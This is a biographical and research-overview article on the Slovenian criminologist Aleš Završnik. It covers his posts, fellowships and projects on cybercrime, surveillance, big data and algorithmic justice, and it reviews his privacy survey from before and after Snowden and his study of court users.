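# Aleš Završnik: career and research in criminology, surveillance and artificial intelligence

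## Training, posts, teaching and fellowships abroad

Aleš Završnik is a Slovenian criminologist and legal scholar who studies how information technology affects crime, policing and the courts. He directs the Institute of Criminology at the Faculty of Law in Ljubljana and is a full professor of criminology at the University of Ljubljana, according to *Dr. Aleš Završnik*, a speaker profile on the Slovenian government's website. His early publications were about cybercrime and surveillance. From 2014 he led research on big data, and later on algorithms and artificial intelligence in criminal justice.

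AI is relevant to criminology because criminologists study social control, or how a society keeps its members within its rules, and institutions now delegate some of that work to computers. In *Editorial*, an essay for the Institute's seventieth anniversary, Završnik (2024) described how institutions record more and more activities, store the records, and use algorithms to turn them into recommendations that someone can act on. He argued that AI tools are reshaping social control and concentrating power in the states and companies that hold the data and the processing capacity.

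Several terms from this area recur throughout his work. Surveillance studies is the academic study of how institutions watch, record and sort people, and with what effects. Big data means very large, varied and fast-growing collections of data, which analysts search by computer to find patterns and make predictions. A risk assessment tool is software that scores how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. Developers can build such a tool from many years of arrest and court records. A scholar of surveillance studies would want to know who appears in those records, who is missing, and how the score affects the person who receives it.

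### The Institute and its subject

The Institute began research in 1954, and the Faculty of Law formally founded it as a scientific institution in 1958. Velikonja (2024) wrote in the Institute's report on its work in 2023 that the Faculty's senate exercises the founder's rights, but the Institute is a separate non-profit legal entity whose main business is research. The two share an address. Završnik works full time for the Institute and is also a professor at the Faculty, according to his entry in the national research register, COBISS's *PhD Aleš Završnik*. The register's page on the organisation, COBISS's *Institute of Criminology at the Faculty of Law*, describes it as one of the oldest criminological institutes in Europe.

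Criminal law defines offences, sets penalties and governs how courts must proceed. Criminologists ask why people commit offences, how police, courts, prisons, schools and families respond, and whether the response achieves anything. They have never quite agreed on what unites these questions. Završnik (2019), surveying several decades of writing in the Slovenian journal *Revija za kriminalistiko in kriminologijo*, recalled that Janez Pečar, the Institute's longest-serving director, called criminology a king without a kingdom. Another contributor, Zupančič, compared it with medicine in 1972, because criminologists take what is useful from psychology and sociology, as doctors do from chemistry and biology to help their patients.

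Pečar's work on white-collar crime in the early 1970s illustrates what this adds to a knowledge of the law. He asked why the authorities so rarely dealt with offenders of high standing. Part of his answer was that such people often had power over those who were supposed to supervise them. Their reputation also helped hide their dealings, and when the damaged property belonged to society as a whole, nobody felt enough of a victim to complain.

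The survey also shows a danger in borrowing from other sciences, an older version of the problem Završnik later took up with algorithms. In 1961 three researchers recorded the electrical brain activity of all 121 young offenders in a correctional home at Radeče and gave them a drawing test and an intelligence test. They concluded that the combination could help decide which treatment each inmate needed, and they proposed a separate institution for the 30–40% who showed marked abnormalities, although they had doubts about the reliability of the brain recordings. By 1969 Kobe was objecting to the use of drugs and surgery to remove aggression in the name of scientific crime control. Later contributors, including Završnik in 2007, warned against presuming that a finding is objective because it comes from inside the brain. Computer scores raise much the same question of how far a court should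 trust a measurement that its makers present as a sign of danger.

### From researcher to director

Završnik holds a doctorate in law, according to an author biography from about 2012 on the site of Akademibokhandeln, a Swedish bookseller. The biography also describes him as an assistant professor and a researcher at the Institute. Neither it nor the research register gives the subject or year of his doctorate, but he must have finished it by 2009, when he was already a postdoctoral fellow. His earliest project in the register, on cybercrime, began in July 2004.

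Završnik has risen through two sets of ranks, one for university teachers and one for researchers. By the academic year 2017/18 he was an associate professor at the Faculty and a research counsellor at the Institute, according to the Council of Europe's *Aleš Završnik*. Research counsellor (*znanstveni svetnik*) is the highest research grade in Slovenia, and seven of the Institute's 28 employees held it in 2023, by Velikonja's count. He was still an associate professor at the end of 2019 and appears as a full professor in the report for 2023. The public record does not date the promotion more closely.

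Završnik became director of the Institute on 1 November 2019, the day after Matjaž Jager's term ended, for a term running to 31 October 2024, according to the Institute's report for 2019 (Bizilj, 2020). In September 2024 the management board confirmed him for five more years, to 31 October 2029. Bizilj listed 22 staff in 2019, and Završnik put the number at over 30 in 2024. Some of the newcomers are lawyers and academics whose main job is elsewhere, so full-time research has probably grown less than the headcount.

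His best-known publication, "Algorithmic justice", a critique of algorithms and big data in criminal justice, dates from the first of these terms. It won the European Society of Criminology's prize for the best article in 2021. In October 2026 COBISS listed 546 publications under his name, but only 17 had a linked record in Scopus, a large international index of academic literature. Those 17 had been cited 439 times. Much of the rest is work for a Slovenian audience. During his two-year postdoctoral project he wrote 17 professional and popular articles, many for the legal weekly *Pravna praksa*.

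### Teaching and doctoral researchers

Završnik teaches three courses, according to University of Ljubljana Faculty of Law's *Aleš Završnik, PhD, Professor*: "Protection of Privacy in Criminal Justice System", "Crime and surveillance in the information society", and "Psychoanalysis and crime". The first two are close to his research. The third seems less closely related, but psychoanalysis has a long history among Slovenian criminologists. As Završnik recounted, they used the theories of the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan to explain how people internalise outside control and begin to supervise their own conduct. Renata Salecl, a colleague who led several projects he worked on, applied the theory to serial and mass murder. In a 2005 article on why people respect legal rules, Završnik used the psychoanalytic account of how a child comes to accept prohibitions.

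He has also taught outside the Faculty. Inštitut za kriminologijo's *Zaključno poročilo raziskovalnega projekta* (2014), the final report on his postdoctoral project, lists teaching at the University of Ljubljana's Faculty of Social Sciences, the University of Maribor's faculty for security studies and the law faculty in Oslo. Since 2019 the Institute has run an autumn school on law and the "digital (r)evolution". The first brought 45 students to Ljubljana for 15 lectures over three days, including one on the automation of criminal justice and another comparing human and machine decision-making. Završnik organised the fifth, in October 2023, with his doctoral student Iva Ramuš Cvetkovič. Its ten speakers covered topics that included copyright and space law.

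Ramuš Cvetkovič is one of three doctoral candidates Završnik has mentored under the national "young researcher" scheme. The Slovenian Research and Innovation Agency (ARIS, formerly ARRS) runs the scheme, which supports a candidate's training under a named mentor. The first was Katja Simončič, from October 2015 to November 2019. She studied consumerism in the clothing industry as a source of social harm, a term criminologists use for damage that the law may not treat as a crime. The second was Pika Šarf, from October 2017 to September 2022. Her work was closer to Završnik's field, and she and Primož Križnar gave the autumn school's lecture on automated criminal justice in 2019. Ramuš Cvetkovič's training ran from 2021 to 2025, according to Velikonja's report.

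### Fellowships, from Geneva to Zürich

Završnik has held four fellowships abroad. The first two were as a fellow of the World Federation of Scientists in Geneva in 2008 and as a postdoctoral fellow at the Max Planck Institute for foreign and international criminal law in Freiburg, Germany, in 2009. The biography on Akademibokhandeln's site gives no topic for either stay, but his books from those years suggest what he was working on. In 2009 he published *Homo Criminalis*, on images of the criminal in a high-tech "risk society", and in 2010 he edited *Crime and Technology*, on how computers change surveillance, privacy, crime and crime control. During this period he was also working on a project in his home country about cybercrime and the surveillance effects of information technology.

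His third fellowship was at the University of Oslo's Department of Criminology and Sociology of Law, from January to June 2012. The Research Council of Norway paid for the visit through Yggdrasil, a mobility programme for doctoral students and younger researchers from abroad, which funded 34% of applicants that year. His topic was "Surveillance and Crime Control", also the English title of the postdoctoral project he was running in Ljubljana. According to Inštitut za kriminologijo, he used the time to compare how countries protect personal data and to build contacts with Oslo's research centre for computers and law. He also prepared a proposal for a book on surveillance in Central and Eastern Europe, which the publisher Ashgate accepted after review. According to the report, surveillance studies relied heavily on British and American experience, and he wanted to add that of countries that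 had left state socialism only two decades earlier.

The fourth was at the Collegium Helveticum in Zürich, an institute that ETH Zürich, the University of Zürich and the city's university of the arts run together. He went for 2017/18 as a EURIAS Fellow, under a European programme that places researchers in institutes for advanced study. Competition was much stiffer than for Oslo, though the comparison is loose because Yggdrasil was open only to early-career researchers. Of 1,020 applicants, 50 got a place, just under 5%, according to COBISS's *J5-6823*, the final report on his big data project. His topic was "Big data and crime control: perils of 'algorithmic justice'". By "algorithmic justice" he means criminal justice in which algorithms and big data inform or make decisions. The report described the fellowship as a direct result of the project, which ended in June 2017.

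Between his stays in Oslo and Zürich, Završnik's focus shifted from the collection of data to its use. His research around the Oslo stay dealt with road cameras, telephone records, supermarket loyalty cards, border databases and drones, and with the rights that should limit what the police and private companies collect this way. In Zürich he largely took the collection for granted and asked what happens when police or courts let a program draw conclusions from the data. The shift was gradual. He was already speaking about crime-forecasting software in a plenary lecture in Budapest in September 2013, and in August 2015 he chaired a colloquium in Ljubljana on whether a computer can decide better than a judge, with Slovenia's justice minister, a judge and a prosecutor on the panel. He also kept the older subject, as the title of his course on crime and surveillance shows.

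His more recent stays abroad have been short staff exchanges within a European project on illiberal systems of government. He spent two weeks in Rome with Libera, an Italian anti-mafia association, in the autumn of 2023 and returned for another two weeks the next spring.

By the time of the Zürich fellowship he was also an independent ethics expert for the European Research Council (ERC), the EU body that funds basic research, and for the Research Executive Agency, which manages other EU research grants. These experts check, among other things, how a proposed study will treat its participants and their personal data, and can ask for changes. The Council of Europe profile lists both roles in 2017/18, and the Institute's reports for 2019 and 2023 still list them. He also helped draft the 2018 ethical charter on AI in judicial systems for the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency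 of justice (CEPEJ), according to IDSF's *Aleš Završnik*, a speaker's page for a security conference. In 2019 he sat on the working group that prepared Slovenia's national AI strategy.

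## Research projects from cybercrime to artificial intelligence

Završnik's first project, in 2004, was about cybercrime. Surveillance first appeared in his project titles in 2008, followed by big data in 2014, automated justice in 2018 and artificial intelligence in November 2019. COBISS lists 20 national research projects he has taken part in, six of which he headed. The table shows the projects in this line of work, including two from a separate list of international projects.

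| Project | Period | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber crime: the emergence of new crimes | July 2004 – June 2007 | Renata Salecl |
| Surveillance and punishment in the information society | February 2008 – January 2011 | Renata Salecl |
| Surveillance and Crime Control | July 2011 – June 2013 | Aleš Završnik |
| Law in the Age of Big Data | July 2014 – June 2017 | Aleš Završnik |
| Automated Justice | July 2018 – June 2021 | Aleš Završnik |
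| Human Rights and Regulation of Trustworthy AI | November 2019 – June 2021 | Aleš Završnik |
| Proteverb (text and speech data) | October 2022 – March 2025 | Aleš Završnik |
| Welfare surveillance (international) | September 2024 – August 2026 | Lior Volinz |
| National regulatory sandbox for AI | October 2024 – September 2026 | Maša Kovič Dine |
| Large language models for digital humanities | October 2024 – September 2027 | Marko Robnik Šikonja |
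| AI4Deliberation (international) | November 2024 – October 2027 | Aleš Završnik, for the Institute's part only |

His other research subjects include hate speech on social networks, the overlap of criminal and immigration law, and violence between pupils.

### Cybercrime and the information society, 2004–2011

Little is on record about the first project beyond its title and a 2007 study of the same name. In 2006–2008 Završnik also took part in four shorter projects on criminal procedure, which covered standards of proof, settlements, the European arrest warrant and the presence of the parties in court. Many of his later objections to algorithms are also about procedure.

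In Salecl's second project, the group turned from offenders' use of computers to how information technology was changing the police, prosecutors, criminal courts, and the bodies that carry out sentences. They studied digital forensics (the recovery of evidence from computers and phones), the weight that courts give to such evidence, and electronic bracelets as a substitute for prison. According to the project's final report, Inštitut za kriminologijo pri Pravni fakulteti v Ljubljani's *Zaključno poročilo o rezultatih raziskovalnega projekta* (2011), the researchers were looking for changes in working culture that do not show up directly in legislation. They hypothesized that a "cult of information" was affecting how the system worked, and they considered this confirmed. But they cited their own collection of essays as support, which can illustrate such a claim but hardly test it.

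Salecl was in charge, but Završnik did much of the work described in the report. He gave all five of the papers it lists at foreign conferences in 2008, in Cairo, Prague, Edinburgh and Sofia. In June 2009 he chaired a conference in Ljubljana on cybercrime and digital forensics, with 14 speakers and an audience of 130 that included prosecutors, detectives, criminal judges and security engineers from banks. He also studied cybercrime during three months at the Max Planck Institute that year, which led to a chapter on how criminal justice systems overreact to threats to computer security.

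By then the response to cybercrime seemed to worry him more than cybercrime did. In November 2008 he asked in the newspaper *Delo* whether concern for security would destroy the internet. In March 2009 he published a short piece in *Pravna praksa* titled "Do you want a computer to judge you?" He was therefore writing about automated judgment five years before he had a project on big data. The dates in the table are best read as showing when he got funding for a subject.

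Two books came out of this project. In *Homo Criminalis* (2009) Završnik argued that genetic tests and brain scans were taking over the role that skull measurements once had in explaining criminals. *Crime and Technology* (2010), which he edited, has six contributors and covers surveillance, privacy at work, hacking, "Nigerian letter" frauds, digital evidence and the forensics of mobile phones.

During the project he also joined the management committees of two COST Actions, Living in Surveillance Societies in 2009 and one on cyberbullying in 2010. COST is a European scheme that pays for networks of researchers, not for the research itself. In September 2010 he hosted a working group of the surveillance network in Ljubljana and organised a colloquium around it, where seven speakers from abroad addressed an audience of 60. The Institute's report describes his part in the two networks as active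 leadership, but he sat on the committees as a member for Slovenia and did not chair them.

### Surveillance and drones, 2011–2013

The postdoctoral project was the first Završnik headed. The agency funded 3,400 research hours, about two years of full-time work for one person. He divided the subject by where people come under surveillance. On the roads, he studied cameras, toll systems and eCall, a planned EU system for automatic emergency calls from cars. At the borders, he studied the powers of Frontex, the EU's border agency, and the second version of the Schengen Information System, a database that European police and border authorities share. His work on policing covered remote searches of computers and the IMSI catcher, a device that collects data from nearby mobile phones. He also studied the loyalty schemes of the largest Slovenian retail chains. The police, drones and resistance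 to surveillance were additions to his original plan.

He was less successful in adding Central and Eastern Europe to a largely British and American field. The main published result was *Crime and Transition in Central and Eastern Europe* (Springer, 2012), which he edited with Alenka Šelih. Its contributors, from seven countries, argued that the transition from socialism had brought harsher penal policies, based partly on ideas imported from the West. Završnik's chapter is about how surveillance moved from state security services to private security firms. The contributors met in Ljubljana in July 2011, the month the project began, so the book probably draws heavily on earlier work.

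The second book was to be Završnik's proposed Ashgate volume on surveillance in the region. Its planned subtitle described a move from one-party dictatorship to the dictates of the market. According to Inštitut za kriminologijo, Ashgate had agreed to publish 85,000 words in 2014 and a draft in English existed. It is unclear from the public record whether the book appeared. Most of the project's other publications were short articles for Slovenian lawyers, so without the Ashgate book the regional comparison rests largely on the 2012 volume and some conference papers.

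The project closed with an international conference, "Spy in the Sky: Regulatory Issues of Drones and Unmanned Aerial Systems", at the Faculty of Law on 23–24 May 2013. Završnik chose the subject because the European Commission had decided to admit drones to civil airspace and American drone strikes had caused public outrage. Ten speakers came from abroad and seven from Slovenia. The organisers worked with the Slovenian drone manufacturer C-Astral, the police and the Information Commissioner, who supervises data protection. Eurocontrol, the European organisation for air traffic, helped with the costs after funding from another European project fell through. In the Institute's report, the organisers claim that it was the first scholarly conference anywhere on the legal implications of drones.

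At the end of 2014, Springer agreed to publish the papers, and *Drones and Unmanned Aerial Systems*, edited by Završnik, came out in 2016. He had planned to finish the project with guidelines for regulating surveillance, but instead he put the effort into the book and into advice on legislation, including an opinion on an amendment to the Criminal Procedure Act.

Završnik had drafted a study of road surveillance with colleagues from the COST network Living in Surveillance Societies, but the network's funding ended in 2013. He studied Slovenian operators of video cameras instead. The results went into a European report by a new COST Action on preventing crime through urban design, whose management committee he had joined.

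### Big data as the turning point, 2014–2017

In the next project, Law in the Age of Big Data, Završnik and his colleagues asked how to regulate privacy, transparency and confidentiality, values that often conflict. Like the surveillance project, it dealt with who may know what. Over the next three years, the focus shifted to which decisions computers may make.

The first clear sign was the colloquium of 31 August 2015 on whether a computer can decide cases better than a judge. Jure Leskovec, a Slovenian computer scientist at Stanford University, gave the main lecture, on why judges make mistakes and how big data could be used to study them. Završnik chaired the panel, which included Leskovec, the justice minister Goran Klemenčič, a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and two researchers from the project. The guest list was unusual for an academic event because some of the speakers could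 have introduced a program for deciding cases or would have had to work with one. The project's final report (*J5-6823 — Final report*, in the national research information system SICRIS) lists the speakers but not their answers to the question.

Work on the older concerns also continued. In October 2015 Zoran Kanduč, a colleague at the Institute, organised a national conference on people, machines and control, where Završnik spoke about a "data tsunami" and how it changes knowledge in criminal justice. At another conference in December, Primož Gorkič talked about encryption. Traditionally a suspect has no duty to hand over evidence, because the police can search for and seize it without his help. But if they seize an encrypted phone, they may be unable to read it unless he cooperates, which brings his right not to incriminate himself back into question.

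By the closing conference, "Big Data: New Challenges for Law and Ethics", held on 22–23 May 2017, the subject had clearly changed. The conference had 38 speakers and 120 participants, who discussed whether computers will decide whom to prosecute and whom to jail, which prediction programs criminal justice systems around the world already use, and how to regulate these programs without holding back the technology. Videos of the lectures are freely available.

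Two books belong to this project. The first, in Slovenian, is *Law and Surveillance in the Age of Big Data*, which SICRIS describes as the first analysis in Slovenia of how big data affects data protection and social control. The second is *Big Data, Crime and Social Control* (Routledge, 2018), a collection on the European Union and the United States that Završnik edited. In slides from his time at the Collegium Helveticum, he used the book to show where his work fits in the field. The criminologist Katja Franko Aas had described in 2004 how criminal justice was moving "from narrative to database", or from a particular person's story to a set of entries. Završnik added a step, "from database to automated justice".

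Some of the project's work does not fit this account, including a survey on privacy before and after Edward Snowden's disclosures and publications on attacks on mobile devices and economic espionage between states. International law has no rule against stealing another state's commercial secrets by computer in peacetime, and the espionage paper suggested the ban on looting as a possible model for one.

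### Automated justice and trustworthy AI, 2018–2021

The Automated Justice project extended well beyond criminal law. SICRIS's *Automated Justice* sets out four areas of research. The first was the use of personal data and algorithms to manipulate voters. The second was sentencing tools, and whether those routinely used in the United States could fit the legal systems of continental Europe. The third was autonomous weapons, and whether they can tell soldiers from civilians and keep civilian harm proportionate, as the law of war requires. The fourth was satellites and other automated systems that monitor the environment, and the sovereignty disputes that can arise when one state observes another's territory.

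The most concrete part of the plan was to build an algorithm for sentencing in Slovenian courts. The aim was mainly to learn from the attempt, because companies usually develop such tools and are unlikely to document where their process goes wrong. All 14 people on the project worked for the Institute, and none is listed as a computer scientist, though the plan included collaboration with that field.

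One project member, Primož Križnar, a legal adviser at a state prosecutor's office, did write a sentencing program. In *Kazenske sankcije in algoritmi*, Križnar (2019) started from two legal principles: people must be able to foresee the consequences of what they do, and courts must decide similar cases similarly. He argued that actual sentencing falls some way short of this. According to SICRIS's *J5-9347 — Interim report*, he argued that the computer program he had written could be fairer and more effective than the present method. He would still leave the final decision to a judge, who would have to check the program's result and explain the sentence. It is unclear from the record whether this was the model in the project plan or a separate effort.

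The same interim report lists Završnik's "Algorithmic justice", which argues that such tools conflict with established rules of criminal procedure. The project therefore produced both a sentencing program and its head's best-known critique of such programs. The two positions overlap, because Križnar also held that his program should be used only if the defendant kept every procedural guarantee. They differ mainly on whether a court could meet that condition in practice.

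The book most closely tied to the project is *Automating Crime Prevention, Surveillance, and Military Operations* (Springer, 2021), which Završnik edited with Vasja Badalič, another team member. It brings together the work on criminal justice and weapons, which are otherwise covered in separate literatures.

From November 2019 Završnik headed a second, more policy-oriented project at the same time, Human Rights and Regulation of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence. The research agency and several ministries funded it, according to IDSF. The researchers planned first to compile an atlas of AI uses, with a special section on public policy and examples of good practice from abroad. SICRIS's *Human Rights and Regulation of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* lists banking, insurance fraud, the courts and law enforcement among the fields to cover. The researchers would then assess AI's effects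 on human rights and on how people see themselves, and make recommendations. The plan also covered mental health, ethical theory and Slovenia's readiness for AI.

There is no record of whether the atlas was published. The project probably led to *Artificial Intelligence, Social Harms and Human Rights* (2023), a collection edited by Završnik and Katja Simončič. The publisher's description repeats part of the project's summary almost word for word, including a list of the social problems that the EU hopes to tackle with AI. Results from these years are hard to credit to one project or the other because nine of the 12 people on the second project also worked on the first. The most visible addition was Ljupčo Todorovski, a computer scientist from the Jožef Stefan Institute, a large scientific institute in Ljubljana.

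### Data access, welfare and deliberation, since 2022

In the Proteverb project, Završnik studied the legal, ethical and technical conditions for using text and speech data in research. The research agency and the Ministry of Digital Transformation funded the work. In *Nadzor nad podatki in raziskovanje v kriminologiji*, one of the project's results, Završnik, Ramuš Cvetkovič and colleagues (2024) argued that Slovenian criminologists get too little access to personal data. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, makes allowances for scientific research, but the bodies that hold the data often hesitate or refuse without good reason.

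Norway was their example of a better system. Registered researchers there can link a population register covering about 8.4 million people, living and dead, to school grades, income, medical diagnoses and criminal records. These researchers can follow children into adulthood and predict fairly accurately which will face lasting exclusion or turn to crime.

This is a surprising position for a critic of surveillance and prediction. Završnik and colleagues briefly addressed the tension, saying that such circumstances only make an outcome more probable and should be a basis for offering help. He had often described data moving from one use to another, so a reader might ask what would keep a register like this from being used for other purposes later.

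Two other projects from this period were more practical. In 2024–2025 Završnik headed a small bilateral project on cyber violence, apparently with Bosnia and Herzegovina, judging by its code. He also worked on User 2030, a study of digital courts that the Supreme Court commissioned, and drew on it for an article about the digitalisation of the Slovenian justice system (Završnik, 2024).

He has also been a member of several recent projects led by others. One is the Institute's long-term research programme, which Salecl heads and which had 25 participants between 2022 and 2026. According to SICRIS's *Social control, criminal justice system, violence and the prevention of victimizations*, a quarter of the programme's plan concerns automated surveillance and how to regulate it through ethical self-regulation, law, and rules built into the design of the systems. Another project, Welfare surveillance,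 is about the algorithms that authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. SICRIS's *Welfare surveillance* lists only two researchers, Lior Volinz as head and Završnik.

The regulatory sandbox project is a joint effort of four organisations. A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a new product under the supervision of the authorities, and the researchers' task was to work out the legal framework for a national AI sandbox. SICRIS's *Development of the legal and conceptual framework for the establishment and operation* lists 15 people, three of them from the Institute, including Završnik. It lists Maša Kovič Dine as head and Vasilka Sancin as a former or secondary head, while University of Ljubljana Faculty of Law's *Research Projects and Programmes* names only Sancin. Završnik is also a member of the project on large language models for the humanities, which runs until September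 2027. His role in it is not on record, though Proteverb covered the law on the kind of text data such models need.

The largest current project is AI4Deliberation, an EU project with 12 partners from eight countries, according to ARG-tech's *New Horizon EU Project*. COBISS lists Završnik as its head, but this refers to the Slovenian part. SICRIS's *Artificial Intelligence for Institutionalised, Multimodal, Gamified, Mass Democratic Deliberations* lists the Institute as the only Slovenian organisation, and the overall coordinator is in Athens, according to CORDIS's *Ethical AI tools for gamified mass deliberation assessment*.

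The partners want to help governments hold public discussions with very large numbers of citizens, but Tambouris (2025) explained in *AI4Deliberation* that careful discussion works best in small groups and tends to lose quality as more people join. AI tools could summarise and translate contributions, group similar arguments, check facts and moderate, while skill points and other game elements would encourage people to take part. Tambouris listed the effect of AI on deliberation as still unknown. The partners planned four trials: a national one in Greece on a draft law, a national one in Italy on climate change, a local one in Germany, and an international one on long Covid with participants from over 100 countries.

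The Institute's known contribution is legal and ethical. In a report for the project, Završnik and colleagues assessed the risks to personal data in the surveys, the observational research and all four trials, including sensitive categories of data that a discussion of long Covid could easily bring up. They also checked eight groups of AI tools against the EU expert group's guidelines for trustworthy AI. These include language models for text or video and tools for moderation, translation, summaries and games.

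## Surveys of the public, camera operators and court users

Most of Završnik's work is legal or theoretical, but he has also collected data on how people view and use surveillance and court technology. The known examples are an online survey about privacy, a study of camera operators, and interviews and group discussions with people who work in the Slovenian courts or deal with them.

### The online privacy survey, 2012–2014

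Završnik ran the survey for his postdoctoral project on surveillance. It had 31 closed questions on cybercrime, personal data and attitudes to surveillance, and four about the respondents. According to Inštitut za kriminologijo, 805 people answered. *The Public Perception of Cyber-Surveillance Before and After Edward Snowden's Surveillance Revelations* (Završnik and Levičnik, 2015) describes two rounds, with 539 respondents between October 2012 and May 2013 and 266 in the next academic year. These add up to 805, so the project report and the article almost certainly describe the same survey. Co-author Pia Levičnik is a lawyer who worked on electronic communications law.

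Završnik deliberately sought young respondents because some researchers argue that "digital natives", people who grew up with the internet, see privacy very differently from their elders. The project surveyed pupils in secondary schools in several regions and invited students through faculty notice boards and email. The respondents were mainly students from the law and social sciences faculties in Ljubljana and the criminal justice and security faculty in Maribor.

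The results therefore describe a group of mostly students who chose to answer, not Slovenes in general. The usual margin of error, about four percentage points either way for a result near 50% in a sample of 539, does not apply because the participants were not selected at random. Recruiting more students in the same way would not fix this. The survey provides very little information about pensioners or people who rarely go online. Comparisons within the sample, such as between one threat and another, are somewhat more reliable, though other groups might rank the threats differently.

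Nine percent of respondents had had personal data stolen online, and 23% said that someone had published compromising photographs of them without permission. Three quarters would go to the police if someone abused their personal data, but only 26% would do so if someone broke into their computer. In that case, 38% would prefer an independent expert. Only 28% had never looked up other people on Google, and about a tenth admitted to some form of deviant behaviour on social networks.

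The best-known figures are about which organisations threaten privacy. Respondents rated each organisation from 1 to 5, and 56% gave internet companies such as Google and Facebook a 4 or 5, compared with 25% for telecommunications companies and 23% for shops with loyalty schemes. The article's abstract says that 56% chose internet companies as the greatest threat, but respondents could give several organisations a 4 or 5, which is why the percentages add up to more than 100. All three figures come from the 2012/13 round, before Snowden's disclosures.

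Seventy percent of respondents were quite or very concerned about the safety of their data on the internet. Yet 52% would give details such as their date of birth, sex and email address for at least 10% off an airline ticket, and 42% would do so for the same discount in an online shop. Fewer would do so to enter a prize draw, which 62% refused. About a quarter thought they had no control over what they revealed on social networks, although almost two-thirds had set their profiles to private.

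Slovenian law at the time required operators to keep records of calls, emails and phone locations for 8 or 14 months, depending on the service. Fifty-three percent of respondents did not know this. Of those who did, 83% had not cut down on their calls or internet use because of it. Only 39.5% knew they could turn to the Information Commissioner if a company would not tell them what data it held on them. Since most respondents were students, many of them in law or security, the general public may well have known less.

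Završnik and Levičnik attributed the willingness to trade data to apathy and resignation rather than naivety. They argued that people who do not believe anyone is protecting their data may as well get something for it. This is plausible, but the survey did not ask respondents for their reasons, and students may simply have thought that a cheaper flight was worth giving out an email address.

### Before and after Snowden

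In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed that American and allied intelligence services were collecting communications data on a huge scale. The first round of the survey happened to take place before this and the second after. The table gives respondents' average ratings, from 1 to 5, of how much foreign intelligence services and SOVA, the Slovenian intelligence agency, threatened their privacy.

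| Service and respondents | 2012/13 | 2013/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign services, all | 1.67 | 2.14 |
| Foreign services, men | 2.09 | 2.48 |
| Foreign services, women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| SOVA, all | 1.76 | 1.99 |
| SOVA, men | 2.17 | 2.13 |
| SOVA, women | 1.55 | 1.90 |

The share of respondents who saw no threat fell from 65% to 48% for one of the two and from 60% to 44% for the other. The Slovenian and English versions of the article differ on which figures belong to which. After the disclosures, the average respondent still saw only a mild threat.

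Završnik and Levičnik (2014), in *Zasebnost po Snowdnu*, the earlier Slovenian version, thought they could attribute the rise to Snowden's disclosures "fairly reliably". The results give this some support, since the rise was about twice as large for foreign services, which the disclosures were about, as for SOVA, and general concern about data on the internet did not change significantly between the rounds.

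But the survey did not follow the same people over time. If the second group differed from the first in age, faculty or political views, its answers could differ even if nobody had changed their mind. Judging by the averages for men, women and the whole sample, men made up about a third of respondents in 2012/13 and about two-fifths in 2013/14. Men gave higher ratings, so this alone would raise the average, but only slightly. With the same mix of men and women in both rounds, the rating for foreign services would still have risen by about 0.43 instead of 0.47. The published figures do not allow the same check for age or faculty.

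Other events of that year could also have contributed, and with only one round before June 2013, we cannot tell whether distrust was already growing. Asking the same people twice would have dealt with the first problem, and several earlier rounds would have helped with the second. Završnik and Levičnik recommended repeating the survey because most of the answers predated both Snowden's disclosures and the 2014 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice struck down the data retention directive.

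They wrote that the disclosures had deepened distrust of internet companies, but their article doesn't support this, because it gives no rating of those companies from after June 2013.

### Camera operators

The same project also studied the operators of video surveillance in Slovenia. The researchers obtained data on about 1,700 operators, sent out a questionnaire, and interviewed the largest operators. According to Inštitut za kriminologijo, the interviews covered the Ministry of Justice, which answered on behalf of the courts, as well as retail chains, Ljubljana's public company for car parks and markets, and the national motorway company. The Institute called the result the first analysis of video surveillance in Slovenia.

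No published results from the surveys have come to light, although several publications were planned. Besides the report for the COST network on urban design, the Institute promised an article in *Revija za kriminalistiko in kriminologijo*, and COBISS's *Z5-4025 — Final report* also describes the Slovenian report as due for separate publication. The figure of 1,700 is for operators, not cameras, and the number who answered the questionnaire is not on record. Without that number, any results would be hard to interpret, because operators who follow the rules are probably more willing to describe what they do.

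The online survey asked the public about the same subject. Of its respondents, 58% supported speed cameras on all stretches of road with fatal accidents in the previous ten years, and 43% supported cameras at traffic lights. Only 41.6% knew that they could complain to the Information Commissioner if an employer or university installed cameras without telling them. Results from the operators might have shown how often cameras were installed without notice.

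Information about surveillance cameras in Slovenia has remained hard to get. *Privatised municipal surveillance on the stage of security theatre in Slovenia*, an article from the European digital rights network EDRi, describes how the campaign group Državljan D asked a municipality for the crime reports that relied on its camera footage, to find out whether the cameras had any effect on crime.

### Court users and digital justice

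The most recent study is also the most informative about how technology works in practice. For the User 2030 project, Završnik, Briški and Plesničar (2024) analysed what 85 people said in 14 focus groups and 19 interviews between 30 May and 21 September 2023. Lora Briški and Mojca M. Plesničar are criminal law and criminology researchers at the Institute. "Court users" here includes junior judges, court staff, prosecutors, attorneys, notaries and bailiffs, as well as people with disabilities, foreigners, business associations, students and people over 65.

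The discussions covered population, society, individuals and technology, and the article is mostly about technology. The researchers sorted the transcripts by theme and reported the range of views with quotations. They gave no percentages, which is reasonable because a sample of 85 people chosen to represent particular groups cannot show how common an opinion is. Such a study is more useful for learning why a tool succeeds or fails.

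Court staff and outside users both saw electronic case files as necessary. Several people can open a file from different places, and nobody has to store the paper. The problems came from the conditions in which staff worked. One registry employee had to ask parties to resend documents as PDFs because the office's computers were too old to open the attachments. Courts could not order their own equipment and had to go through the Supreme Court. Some judges were used to underlining and sticking notes on paper, so they had electronic files printed out and staff had to maintain both versions. Another user had bought a program for his own computer that linked passages in a file to the attachments. The researchers admired his initiative but warned that such private solutions lead to inconsistency and errors.

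Opinions on recording hearings were more divided. Traditionally, a Slovenian judge listens to a witness and dictates a summary of the answer to a typist. Over the past decade, judges have also been able to record the hearing and have a typist transcribe everything. This removes the risk that the judge's summary will distort what the witness said, and people do not have to wait for the dictation. But the summary also cut the testimony down to what mattered for the decision. One junior judge compared a 100-page transcript with the five pages that dictation would have produced. A prosecutor complained of searching for a single sentence and finding it on page 200. An attorney also thought that recording produced a lot of useless material, but could not imagine going back to dictation.

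Typists seem to have fared worst. They still attend the hearings and then have to transcribe long recordings, sometimes in regional dialect, for low pay. The authors linked these conditions to high turnover and difficulty in recruiting. The courts responded with a speech-to-text program called Tipko, which the Ljubljana District Court had introduced but staff elsewhere were still waiting for. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people, whom the developers had not originally had in mind, were also waiting for it, because live text would let them follow a hearing and take part without relying on written notes.

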